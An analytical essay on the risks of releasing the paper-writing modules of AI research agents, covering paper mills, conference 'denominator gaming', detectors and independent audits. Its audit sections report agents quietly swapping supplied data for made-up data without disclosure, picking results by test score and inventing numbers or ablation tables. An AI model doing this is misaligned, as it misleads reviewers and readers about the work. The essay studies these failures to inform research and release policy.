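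Some gibberish papers are published for the sake of their reference lists. Cabanac and Labbé found that some people had edited the bibliographies to include real papers, which gained extra citations as a result.

SCIgen produced only 75 of every million papers in the literature during its first decade and a half. But it is a weak guide to the harm modern tools could do, because anyone who reads a SCIgen paper can tell that it is nonsense, so such papers could be accepted only where nobody read them. A modern writing module can produce a paper that makes sense, which makes the same kind of abuse possible at many more venues.

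Shan and colleagues describe a way to benefit even from fake papers that reviewers reject, which they call denominator gaming. Many conferences accept a fairly constant share of submissions. From 2021 to 2025, NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5%, with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. If a conference sticks to its usual rate, each extra submission adds a fraction of an acceptance. A cheat could therefore submit large numbers of worthless papers to make room for a few real ones.

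Suppose that a conference accepts 25% of submissions and receives 10,000 papers from human authors. It would normally accept 2,500 of them. Now someone adds 2,000 fakes, which brings the total to 12,000 and the number of acceptances to 3,000. If reviewers reject every fake, all 3,000 places go to the human authors, whose acceptance rate rises to 30%. In general:

human acceptance rate = usual rate × (1 + fake papers ÷ human papers)

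In this case, that is 25% × (1 + 2,000 ÷ 10,000) = 30%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the scheme is less attractive than it looks. A cheat with 20 real papers in the pool would expect 6 acceptances instead of 5. At $3.33 per fake, that extra acceptance would cost about $6,700, and the other 499 extra places would go to other people. The scheme is more attractive to someone whose papers are just below the usual cutoff, since the extra places go to papers like those. It is also more attractive to a paper mill with hundreds of clients at the same conference.

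The scheme also depends on organisers keeping to their usual rate during an obvious flood of fakes. The rate's stability in past years is limited evidence that they would, because most submissions then were presumably genuine. Organisers could also remove fakes before counting, although Shan and colleagues reply that this only moves the work from reviewers to organisers and risks throwing out honest papers.

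Shan and colleagues showed that the process is technically feasible. They used an existing research agent to write one paper and their own software to register an account and submit the paper through OpenReview, the platform many of these conferences use, and then withdrew it. They report no case of anyone gaming a conference this way. For someone who did, the writing module would be the most useful part of a research agent, and the discovery loop would be almost irrelevant.

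### How much comes from published research agents?

None of these studies separates papers written by published research agents from papers that people wrote with chatbots or bought from paper mills, and there may be no reliable way to do so from the text alone. Cabanac and Labbé could identify SCIgen's output because the program builds its sentences from a fixed grammar. Research agents write with the same base models everyone else uses, so a detector can at best show that AI wrote a passage, not which program sent the prompt.

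The AI Scientist came out in August 2024, two months after Kusumegi and colleagues' data ended, so the rise in output that they measured must have come almost entirely from chatbots and similar writing aids. By September 2024, according to Liang, Manning and Zou (2025), language models had already modified the text of up to 22% of computer science papers. The NHANES count stops on 9 October 2024, so a paper from a newly released agent would have had hardly any time to get through a journal.

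Paper mills may account for some of the NHANES papers, but nobody has measured how many. The lead author was based in China for 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 and for 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Suchak and colleagues suggest that this could reflect career incentives there or a few small groups producing papers in bulk, but they explicitly decline to attribute individual papers to mills. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals, which is a problem for editors whoever wrote them.

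For more recent papers, the amount of AI text is a rough clue to how many were written automatically, because an unedited paper from a research agent should be entirely AI-written. Very few submissions to ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written, and only 9% had more than half AI content, according to the analysis that Plagiarism Today describes. Most authors still seemed to be using AI as an assistant.

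*AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison. The organisers ran submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and flags those that appear to contain AI text.

| Type of paper | Year | At least half of passages flagged | Every passage flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers | 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
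| Position papers | 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |

A paper with every passage flagged may still contain human writing, since a passage can mix human and machine text. When the organisers rechecked the 2026 position papers using passages of about 100 words, the share with every passage flagged fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. They eventually rejected 178 position papers without review for breaking the track's rules on AI writing.

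Position papers argue for a view and often need no experiments, so a chatbot can draft one and a research agent adds little. Papers on datasets and evaluations are closer to what research agents produce, and only 2.1% of them had every passage flagged. That suggests unedited agent papers were still rare in that track in 2026, though the estimate would miss agent papers that people had revised or had disguised with software made to fool detectors. The share of dataset and evaluation papers with at least half their passages flagged rose almost eightfold in a year, which seems more likely to come from ordinary authors getting used to chatbots than from autonomous agents.

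The jump at ICLR 2027 is harder to explain. By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download DeepScientist or one of its rivals, so the timing no longer rules out research agents as a cause. But base models and coding assistants had also improved greatly over the same year, and either could have helped honest researchers finish more work. No published analysis breaks the roughly 60,000 submissions down by the tools their authors used, so the agents' share could be tiny or large.

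## Can others rebuild a withheld writing module?

Even if published research agents account for many of the weak papers now reaching reviewers, withholding one writing module helps only if the people who wanted it can't get their papers written some other way, and most of them probably can. Several public agents already write papers, and general-purpose coding agents can do it with little more than written instructions. The best dedicated writing tools produce better papers than a plain base model, but at least one published tool offers no clear improvement.

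### The harm that a release adds

The relevant measure is marginal risk, the extra harm that a release causes. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess it for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first names a specific threat, then establishes how much of that harm already occurs and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then asks what the release would add and how easily defenders could respond. Kapoor and colleagues found that many studies of misuse had left out parts of this analysis.

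For a writing module, the benefit of withholding is roughly a product of four factors:

benefit = would-be misusers × share who need this module × share who find no substitute × harm per misuser

Would-be misusers are people who would submit unchecked or false papers if it took little effort. The second factor excludes those who have no use for a module that writes up an agent's experiments, perhaps because they write their own text. The third excludes those who would find another tool that does the job. Someone who finds a poorer tool and does half as much damage counts as half a person.

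The numbers below are only illustrative. They are based on an assumed ten papers per misuser and 3.6 hours of review per paper, the earlier estimate for ICLR 2026.

| | Few substitutes | Many substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who need this module | 50% | 10% |
| Share who find no substitute | 40% | 2% |
| Harm per misuser | 36 reviewer-hours | 36 reviewer-hours |
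| Benefit of withholding | 7,200 reviewer-hours | 72 reviewer-hours |

Withholding a module saves about four years of full-time work when there are few substitutes, but less than two weeks when there are many, even if the number of misusers and the harm each does stay the same. So evidence that many people would like to abuse a module doesn't show that withholding it does much good. These savings also don't account for anything that honest users lose.

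### Agents that already write papers

The AI Scientist had been public for a year when the DeepScientist team announced its policy in September 2025. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) had also released the full code of version 2. The writing stage became simpler as base models improved. Version 1 built up a manuscript through many small edits, while version 2 drafts it in a single pass and then has a reasoning model criticise and revise the draft.

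Agent Laboratory was public too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Laboratory's last phase as a "paper-solver" module that writes the report. AI-Researcher, a system from the University of Hong Kong, has a Documentation Agent that works from the project's code and logs. *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues) says the agent outlines the paper using templates for the field, fills in the sections, and then uses academic checklists to catch errors and omissions.

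More systems followed in 2026. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that divides research into 23 stages, four of which outline, draft, review and revise the paper. A complete run costs $3 to $15 in model fees. PaperClaw, from the University of Tokyo, can start with only a field of study. According to *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it keeps testing hypotheses until it judges the evidence sufficient, then chooses a venue and writes a paper in that venue's format. OpenAGS, another framework that goes from literature review to manuscript, has an MIT licence and can use a model running on the user's own computer, so users need not depend on a model supplier.

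These agents aren't perfect substitutes for a missing part of DeepScientist. *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these agents' writing modules expect files from the same agent's experiment stages. Someone with only DeepScientist's discovery loop would have to convert its output for another agent's writing module, or rerun the whole project in that agent.

### A coding agent with written instructions

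A general-purpose coding agent avoids that problem because it can read whatever files are in a folder. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a base model run programs and edit documents as well as answer questions.

In Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the experimental output and outlined a paper, which Claude Code then completed section by section. Three of the four research attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, before the writing stage. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. People still had to edit the draft with Claude Code in two rounds, one to improve its flow and one to tone down overoptimistic claims.

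Ten months later, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) described a system that produced finished papers with less help. The system was Codex with an instruction document of about 7,300 words and two shorter documents, one on choosing a question and one on peer review. It had no separate writing module and no custom code to coordinate the stages. All five reported runs went from choosing a question to a revised paper, with experiments on a laptop and no research advice from people. In each run, a second AI model reran the study and reviewed the first draft, and Codex then revised the draft.

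Two more AI reviewers judged the five papers to be at or near the standard of a workshop, which is easier to get into than a main conference. Clarity was the lowest or joint-lowest of their six scores, averaging 2.3 out of 5 from one reviewer and 2.0 from the other. A good writing module might therefore have improved these papers, but Codex finished them without one.

DeepScientist's public writing component is also largely a text file of instructions, and Tessl's catalogue lists another for polishing prose to match the style of the *Nature* journals. The module withheld in 2025 may have been more elaborate, but someone who knew what it did could probably have written a rough equivalent in a few days. Outsiders have rebuilt even GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3, which, unlike a set of instructions, required expensive training.

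### Dedicated writers against plain models

Substitutes exist, but they may not be good enough. Song and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using 200 papers from two leading conferences, CVPR 2025 and ICLR 2025. They had a language model reduce each paper to a short summary of the idea and a log of the experiments, with the title, authors and citations removed. They then gave this material and the original figures to three writing systems: a single call to a base model, the writing stage of The AI Scientist version 2, and PaperOrchestra, a dedicated writing system the team had built at Google. All three used the same underlying models.

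Two AI reviewers scored the results out of 10. Each cell below gives both scores.

| Writer | Model calls | Minutes per paper | CVPR papers | ICLR papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1 | 3.3 | 4.60, 6.35 | 3.22, 6.35 |
| AI Scientist version 2 | 40–45 | 35.1 | 4.22, 6.30 | 3.42, 6.04 |
| PaperOrchestra | 60–70 | 39.6 | 5.12, 6.93 | 4.10, 7.03 |
| Original human paper | | | 5.95, 7.07 | 5.81, 7.48 |

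The single call beat The AI Scientist's writer in three of the four comparisons. It also cited more of the essential references. On the CVPR papers it found 61% of them, while The AI Scientist found 36%, even though The AI Scientist searches repeatedly for papers to cite. A misuser would have lost almost nothing if that writing stage had been withheld.

AI judges scored PaperOrchestra above the other two AI writers. When 11 AI researchers compared papers side by side, they also preferred it, with a win rate 14 to 38 percentage points above the others'. Song and colleagues were testing their own system, but the human preferences make it unlikely that favourable AI judges explain its whole advantage. A very good writing module is therefore of some use to someone who wants to misuse a research agent.

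A single call is also a weak baseline, since anyone can use a coding agent that rereads and corrects its draft. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such agents with its own writing module, which is part of a research agent for applied mathematics. Each system had to write a paper from the same proofs, results, figures and references, all taken from one project. The dedicated module, running on GPT-5.1, scored 9.31 out of 10. The best plain coding agent on that model scored 7.12, but Claude Code running the newer GPT-5.4 scored 8.75.

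This seems to show that a better base model can make up most of the difference, but the evidence is limited. Codex's score fell from 7.12 to 5.77 when it moved to the newer model. ARIS, a package of scientific-writing instructions, raised Codex's score with both models and lowered Claude Code's with both. Some of these differences are probably noise, since the test involved writing only one paper and used language models as judges. The team also chose one of its own projects for the test.

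Zhang and colleagues compared whole research systems. They gave three coding agents short guidelines for each stage of research and had them write 117 computer science papers, at about $9 each. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, compared with 5.06 for papers from FARS, a closed research system that reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper. The reviewer was not good at telling strong papers from weak ones, since it scored accepted human-written ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points from human reviewers. The result still matters for misuse, because someone trying to cheat only needs a paper that looks good.

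Plain agents are also improving without anyone releasing a writing module. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to reconstruct the full text of 51 published papers from summaries averaging 463 words, along with each paper's figures, tables, references and any available code. On a five-point scale for how well the key content came across, Claude Code's score rose from 3.49 with Claude Sonnet 4 to 3.86 with Sonnet 4.6, and Codex's rose from 3.26 with GPT-5 to 3.59 with GPT-5.4. All of these models are now out of date. A writing module that was clearly better than the alternatives in September 2025 could easily have lost much of its lead within a year.

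### Friction, defaults and delay

Even an easy substitute takes some effort to find and set up, and casual misusers may not bother. Someone who would click a button marked "write paper" might give up if they had to install several programs, pay for access to a model and sort through experiment files.

Friction of this kind is most likely to deter people who would never have got DeepScientist's discovery loop running, and does less to stop the people selective open-sourcing is meant to stop. Anyone who has the loop working has already installed a research agent, connected it to a base model and paid for experiments, so asking a coding agent to write up the results is a small additional step.

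A better reason to withhold the module is that DeepScientist's writing stage started automatically, so each apparent success would have left the user with a finished manuscript. Some users who had only meant to run experiments would probably have submitted one. Without the module, they would have had a folder of results and would have had to decide whether those deserved a paper. Many would plausibly have stopped there, but none of these tests measured how users behave.

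Another argument for withholding the module is that an integrated writer has direct access to the experiment records, so its papers can be more consistent than a chatbot's. In Zhang and colleagues' test of plain coding agents, the reported results didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of those by Moonshot's Kimi Code. Miyai and colleagues found that Claude Code's reconstructions contradicted the original paper on important points more than 10 times on average, and Codex's about three times.

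AutoResearchClaw shows how an integrated writer can avoid such errors. It keeps a register of every number its experiments produce, fills the tables from that register, and rejects a draft if its main sections contain a number that isn't in the register. When Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten topics without these checks, the number of papers that passed its quality threshold rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no experiment record.

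A cheat would do better to switch the checks off, which open-source code allows. Most reviewers see only the manuscript and can't tell whether it matches the logs. But if the checks stay on, they can prevent some bad papers. In a related experiment with 70 runs, 13 failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at the drafting stage because there were no usable results to report. A chatbot would have no rule to stop in that situation unless the user added one. If careless users switched from chatbots to a writing module with these checks, releasing it could do less harm than withholding it.

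But a paper can match its records and still not be worthwhile. One AutoResearchClaw run compared eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. A flaw in the experiment gave all eight the same result, zero bias. The system wrote the paper anyway, and the paper passed the number check because the zeros were real measurements. A careless user could submit a paper like that, and a reviewer who asked for the logs would find that they matched the paper.

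Withholding can also delay the extra harm to reviewers. If substitutes take six months to catch up, journals have those six months to prepare. Some venues adapt quickly, as NeurIPS did with its 2026 position papers. But editors can prepare only if they know roughly what is coming and when, and the DeepScientist team gave no date for releasing its core code.

Withholding a writing module delays others most when the module is far ahead of the available alternatives. DeepScientist's module may have been ahead in September 2025, judging by the scores an AI reviewer gave its papers. But those papers also had unusually good results to report, so it isn't clear how much the writing module contributed to the scores. Without a test of the 2025 module and its rivals on the same material, nobody outside the team can tell how long withholding it could have delayed others.

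### Why one team's restraint can fail

Even a module with no good substitute stays scarce only while every team that can build one holds back. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They considered groups whose members all want to do good but judge an action's effects differently, and in which any member can act alone. The most optimistic member's judgement then determines whether the action is taken. That member is more likely than the others to be overestimating the benefits, so the group acts too often.

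Suppose that releasing a powerful writing module would do more harm than good, and that each team able to release one has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. If five teams decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten teams it is 65%. The risk grows with the number of teams even if each is equally careful, because one mistake is enough when published code is almost impossible to recall.

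As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their reasons before anyone acts, follow a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence than they would if they were the only ones able to act. In the five-team example, a harmful release under majority rule would require at least three teams to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%. Majority rule would also block a useful release that most teams wrongly thought harmful.

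Real teams are less independent than these calculations assume. They read the same papers and all gain citations and attention from releasing code, so their mistakes are likely to coincide. A vote among teams that all underestimate the danger gives little protection. Some teams also disagree about what is good for science, and comparing risk estimates may not resolve that disagreement. Yamada and colleagues published all of The AI Scientist version 2 to encourage further development and to discuss AI's role in science openly.

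Effective coordination would therefore take more than an agreement among a few laboratories. The teams would have to decide what counts as a writing module, which is difficult when a text file can serve as one, and what would have to change before anyone could release one. They would also need cooperation from code-hosting sites, the catalogues that distribute instruction files, and the companies behind the base models, whose coding agents are the most convenient substitute. Those companies could train their agents to refuse to report results that they can't find in a user's files. They could hardly make the agents refuse to draft papers at all, since many honest researchers pay for that help. Users could also still turn to open-weight models. Because so many paper-writing tools are already public, an agreement could at best restrict future modules that were much better than the existing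 ones.

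## What is lost when the writing module is withheld?

When a developer withholds a writing module, outsiders mainly lose the ability to check how the agent turns results into claims. Honest users also lose a drafting tool, but that loss is usually small because they can use the same substitutes that cheats use. Outsiders can't check the withheld module by testing a substitute, because how Claude Code writes papers reveals little about the errors that DeepScientist's module makes. Developers could make up for much of the lost scrutiny by publishing complete logs and a fair sample of papers, but most don't publish logs.

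### Checking claims about paper quality

Weng and colleagues reported that an AI reviewer would have accepted three of DeepScientist's five papers. Even if those five were a random sample of the system's output, that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. An outsider with the writing module could generate 50 more papers and get a much better estimate. Without it, they can't tell how typical the published papers are.

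The 28 rival papers that DeepScientist used for comparison raise the same problem, because they might have been hand-picked. Ten of them came from The AI Scientist, whose code anyone could run, so the DeepScientist team could have generated new papers to remove that doubt.

Outsiders can still do some evaluation with papers alone. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) uses automated reviews from several models to compare CycleResearcher, data-to-paper and both versions of The AI Scientist. A developer who withholds the writing module could support such comparisons by publishing every paper the system has written, or a random sample with the total number stated. This would show how good the system's papers were on the developer's chosen tasks, but not on tasks chosen by others.

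### What independent audits have found

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of The AI Scientist by running it themselves. They gave it a simple film-recommendation program and asked it for ways to reduce the program's energy use. The agent proposed ten ideas and the team added two. The agent's novelty check passed all 12, including well-known techniques. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and the other seven led to papers, which cost an average of $6 each in model fees.

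Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Four also had structural faults, such as missing figures or a section containing only the placeholder "Conclusions Here". In one experiment, the agent planned to compare four settings of a method but never changed the setting, and it did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared more accurate than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design.

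Lu and colleagues had disclosed that the system could invent entire sets of results, but said this was rare. Beel and colleagues counted any incorrect number, so the two findings are compatible. Still, few readers of the original paper would have expected wrong numbers in more than half of the manuscripts.

The team also modified the code so that the system's self-review component could assess human-written papers. Human reviewers had accepted five of the ten papers tested, while the AI reviewer accepted only one. This seems to conflict with the near-human accuracy that Lu and colleagues reported, but their results suggest why. When they used the reviewer's accept-or-reject verdicts, it rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. It came close to human accuracy only after they replaced those verdicts with a cutoff on its numerical score. A user who ran the released code and read the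 verdict would have got the harsher judgment, without the score cutoff.

The test was small, with one dataset and seven papers, and used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Newer agents probably make fewer of these mistakes. The test still shows which findings depend on the writing module. Beel and colleagues could have found the novelty and coding failures without that module, because those occurred in the discovery loop. But to find the wrong numbers, they had to compare each paper with the experiments behind it.

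#### Catching errors from the paper alone

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, ran a larger audit of two open systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist version 2. They invented a task so the base models could not have memorised its answers. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and the agent must develop a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences.

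In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a legitimate score could be no higher than about 80% or 70%, respectively. In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist version 2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, rather than training on the test data, and the papers it wrote sometimes failed to mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

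The team also found problems in how the agents chose datasets and results. Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 test datasets, and in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list. The AI Scientist version 2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best existing scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. The researchers also tested whether agents choose results by their test scores, which makes a method look better than it is. They altered the records of five candidate experiments so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist version 2 selected that candidate in 49% of trials, after never selecting it with the original records.

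Luo and colleagues didn't need a writing module for most of this. They stopped the dataset-choice runs before the agents had written anything, and the candidate test involved only the experiment stage. Outsiders can therefore still audit a good deal if a developer publishes the whole discovery loop. But without the writing module, or at least the papers it produces, they can't find omissions such as the undisclosed change of data.

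Luo and colleagues then tested how well an AI auditor could catch such flaws. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of detection rules and either the project's paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy with paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code | False alarms with paper, logs and code |
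|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. Access to the logs and code raised its accuracy by 25 to 35 points for test data leaks and misused metrics, and by 15 to 17 points for the other two flaws. The overall gain may be somewhat inflated because the agents rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so the team planted those flaws by hand. It planted leaks by editing the code and logs, which may have left nothing in the paper for the auditor to notice.

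The false alarms would also be a problem in practice, because most conferences presumably receive far fewer flawed papers than sound ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions have one of these flaws. At the overall rates, the auditor would catch 78 of them and wrongly flag 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The auditor would be useful for deciding which papers a person should check, but not for rejecting papers automatically. A current model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025.

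### Examples for building detectors

Detectors of machine-written papers have to be trained and tested on examples. For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) collected 1,173 AI-generated papers with fabricated results and 1,215 human-written ones, all about language technology. Their detector looks mainly at tables. It uses a language model to compare how predictable a table's row and column labels are with how predictable its numbers are, because the gap differs between real and fabricated tables.

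On papers similar to its training examples, the detector ranked a random fabricated paper as more suspicious than a random real one 98.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.987). On less similar papers, this fell to 88.3%, so the share of pairs it ranked in the wrong order was nine times as high. A detector built without examples from a new writing module could lose accuracy in the same way.

Other detectors have worked better on unfamiliar material. The detectors for mathematical text in *SnapJudge* (2026) worked on models and subjects absent from their training data. They also outperformed Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used. *Science or Slop?* (2026) assesses reasoning instead of wording, using six measures of a paper's structure, argument and supporting material such as figures. It paired 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on similar problems, and its measures identified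 the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 68.7% for Binoculars, a general text detector. A method like this may depend less on knowing which program wrote a paper, because many systems share the weaknesses it detects.

Detector builders can also generate examples with the many public agents, so they lose little if a withheld module resembles those agents, and more if it writes in a new way or much better. But withholding also prevents the most misuse when a module is much better than the alternatives. In that case, the developer can publish samples, as the BadScientist team did, but it needs to publish enough of them. *Science or Slop?* used 390 papers, whereas DeepScientist had produced five.

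### Help with drafting

Honest researchers who would have used the module have to write their papers some other way, and most can use a chatbot. Beel and colleagues judged in early 2025 that tools like The AI Scientist had little practical value, while ChatGPT already helped substantially with writing.

Researchers whose first language isn't English may lose more, since they seem to gain the most from AI writing help. But the gains that Kusumegi and colleagues measured came from general writing aids, which remain available when an agent's writing module is withheld. There seems to be no direct evidence on what these researchers lose when only the integrated module is missing.

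Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, object to blanket bans on AI writing because such bans ignore legitimate uses, such as improving the language, and lead people to hide their AI use. This is a good argument against a journal banning all AI text, but a weak one against withholding a single module. In their example of legitimate use, an author gives a language model verified references and notes, asks it to organise them, and then checks every claim. A chatbot is well suited to that, whereas a module that writes the whole paper automatically would make it easier for the author to skip their part of the work.

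Honest users lose the module's direct link to the experiment records. This matters most to careful users with hundreds of measurements and little time, who would have to check every figure a chatbot copied. A coding agent that can read the files removes some of this difficulty.

### Whether findings need a paper

Lu and colleagues give a different reason for including a writing module. They argue that papers let people understand and benefit from what an agent has learned, let reviewers judge its work by established standards, and can describe almost any kind of research. If they are right, a discovery loop without a writer could produce results that people report badly or not at all.

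Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some successful AI discovery systems don't write papers. FunSearch, for example, searches for computer programs that solve mathematical problems, and anyone can run and score those programs to check the results without a manuscript. Others can also test the code for DeepScientist's improved text detector on the same benchmark, but a higher score doesn't show why the method works or when it might fail.

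An explanation doesn't have to be a conference paper, however. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents write a plain-language report after each round of research and update a running summary of the evidence. The research institute Ai2 has a hosted version of AutoDS, its discovery tool with open code, called AutoDiscovery. According to *AutoDS* (Majumder and Agarwal, 2025), users can follow findings as AutoDiscovery tests hypotheses and can audit every result. Queen and colleagues, who built a competing system, complain that AutoDiscovery and similar tools often bury their reasoning in large notebooks or disorganised logs. Lu and colleagues are therefore right that people need a readable account of what an agent did, but a developer can provide one without releasing software that formats it for a conference.

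Releasing a writing module may also do little about unreported results. Only DeepScientist's 21 successful ideas could reach its writing stage, so the other 1,087 it tested would have gone unreported in papers even if the module had been public. Knowing about some of those failures could save other researchers time, but they would need the logs to learn about them. Releasing a module that writes up only successes could make the published record more one-sided.

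There is no good evidence on whether people make more reporting mistakes than a writing module when working from the same results. The closest evidence comes from *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured "claim drift", an unresolved mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it. The paper's own system, which links claims to evidence throughout a project, had drift rates of 3.6% to 16.7% across three research areas. Three comparison systems did worse in every area. The developers were testing their own system, but the result fits Beel and colleagues' finding that a system can write a complete paper and still get its numbers wrong.

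### Where to cut the system

How much outsiders lose also depends on what the developer withholds. Withholding all of DeepScientist's third stage would have taken away its follow-up experiments too, and those are scientific checks.

These checks matter because an agent that tries many ideas on one benchmark will probably have some lucky successes. DeepScientist tested 600 ideas for detecting AI-written text and reported seven successes. If each useless idea had a 1% chance of beating the old score by luck, 600 tests would produce about six false successes. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the best detector improved too much for luck to be a likely explanation. But the best language-model speed-up was only 1.9%, so a careful user would want to try it on other data before believing it.

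A writing tool can also produce worse papers when it has no ablation experiments to report. An early version of The AI Scientist's writing prompt required ablations in every paper. Lu and colleagues report that when the agent had run none, it sometimes invented a whole table of results. They solved the problem by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. Someone who attached a chatbot to DeepScientist's first two stages could easily recreate the problem, because a standard conference paper needs ablations and the released stages wouldn't run them.

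A better policy would be to release the follow-up experiments, with a plain table of results that includes failures, and withhold only the part that drafts the manuscript. This would do just as much to stop automatic paper writing while letting honest users keep the checks. It would help cheats slightly, since they could copy real ablation results into a paper, but the paper would at least contain real experiments.

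### Can logs and sample papers replace the module?

Supporters of withholding can reply that outsiders don't need the writing module if they have the papers it produces and the logs behind them. Luo and colleagues' results support this for reviewing a particular paper. A reviewer checking whether a submission left out failed runs needs that project's logs, which the writing module wouldn't supply. Luo and colleagues recommend that AI-generated papers come with logs and code, as do Beel and colleagues.

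The logs have to be usable, though. Queen and colleagues' system saves each step of a project in an organised record that an AI "audit agent" can search. The researchers planted errors in research projects and asked people to find them. The share of reported problems that matched a planted error was nine times as high among people who had the audit agent as among people who had only the paper and code. The group with the agent also had better records, so it isn't clear how much the records contributed. The agents also found a real case in which the system had accessed test data while developing a model. The team traced this to a particular round, restored an earlier version and repeated the work.

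According to *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026), a good record should let an auditor find the evidence for each claim, the step that introduced the claim and the test that led the system to accept it. The record should also distinguish entries made during the run from those reconstructed afterwards. Otherwise, an agent could write a tidy history that agrees with its paper and omits the failed attempts.

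Even perfect logs can't show what a module would have done with different results. In the leaf-disease project, for example, three runs showed a doubtful gain of 0.6 points. An auditor with the writing module could submit those results 100 times, count how many of the papers present them as a real improvement, then repeat the test with the gain set to zero. Luo and colleagues' most informative tests also altered the inputs, with up to 1,000 runs per condition. A developer could run such tests on request, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so properly.

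Complete logs may also reveal much of what the developer wants to withhold. A log of the writing stage would normally include the prompts, and good written instructions are enough for a coding agent to draft papers. As a partial solution, Binkyte and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive text with a hash, a short code calculated from the original that would change if anyone edited it. An auditor who later sees the original in confidence can confirm that it is the same text. Everyone else learns only that the text exists, so they can't use it to find errors.

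Only nine of the 24 systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues came with random seeds or run logs, far fewer than came with code. The share was similar (eight of 19) among systems that worked only on AI and machine learning. Sixteen of the 24 came with an explanation of how the reported results were chosen. A second person who classified ten of the systems agreed with 90% of the judgements about released material but only 60% of those about the choice of results, so the figures for released material are more reliable.

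The DeepScientist team planned to release logs from about 1,100 experiments but didn't mention releasing any from the writing stage, so outsiders might have been able to check the experiments without seeing how the system turned them into papers.

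## Is the writing module the most dangerous part?

The writing module is probably not the most dangerous part. It is the main concern for only one of the four risks compared here, unreliable papers, and even there some serious errors arise during the experiments. The discovery loop matters much more for dangerous research, faster AI development and agents that act outside their limits. The DeepScientist team could still have been right to withhold the writing module instead, because the discovery loop also provides most of the agent's benefits.

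| Risk | What the discovery loop adds | What the writing module adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable papers | False or fragile results | Invented details and a finished manuscript |
| Dangerous research | Methods that work | Little, apart from false literature |
| Faster AI development | Better AI methods | Almost nothing |
| Agents acting outside their limits | Agents that run code for weeks with internet access | Little, if it only reads results and edits a draft |

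### Dangerous research

Someone who wants to make a new toxin or computer virus needs a method that works and has little use for a paper about it. DeepScientist's first two stages, which the team planned to publish, are designed to find methods that work.

Weng and colleagues tested for this danger by asking the system to create computer viruses. They ran it on OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus. The models refused in every case and ended the research, correctly calling the task illegal and harmful. The team took this as evidence that the base models' safety training is a critical layer of defence.

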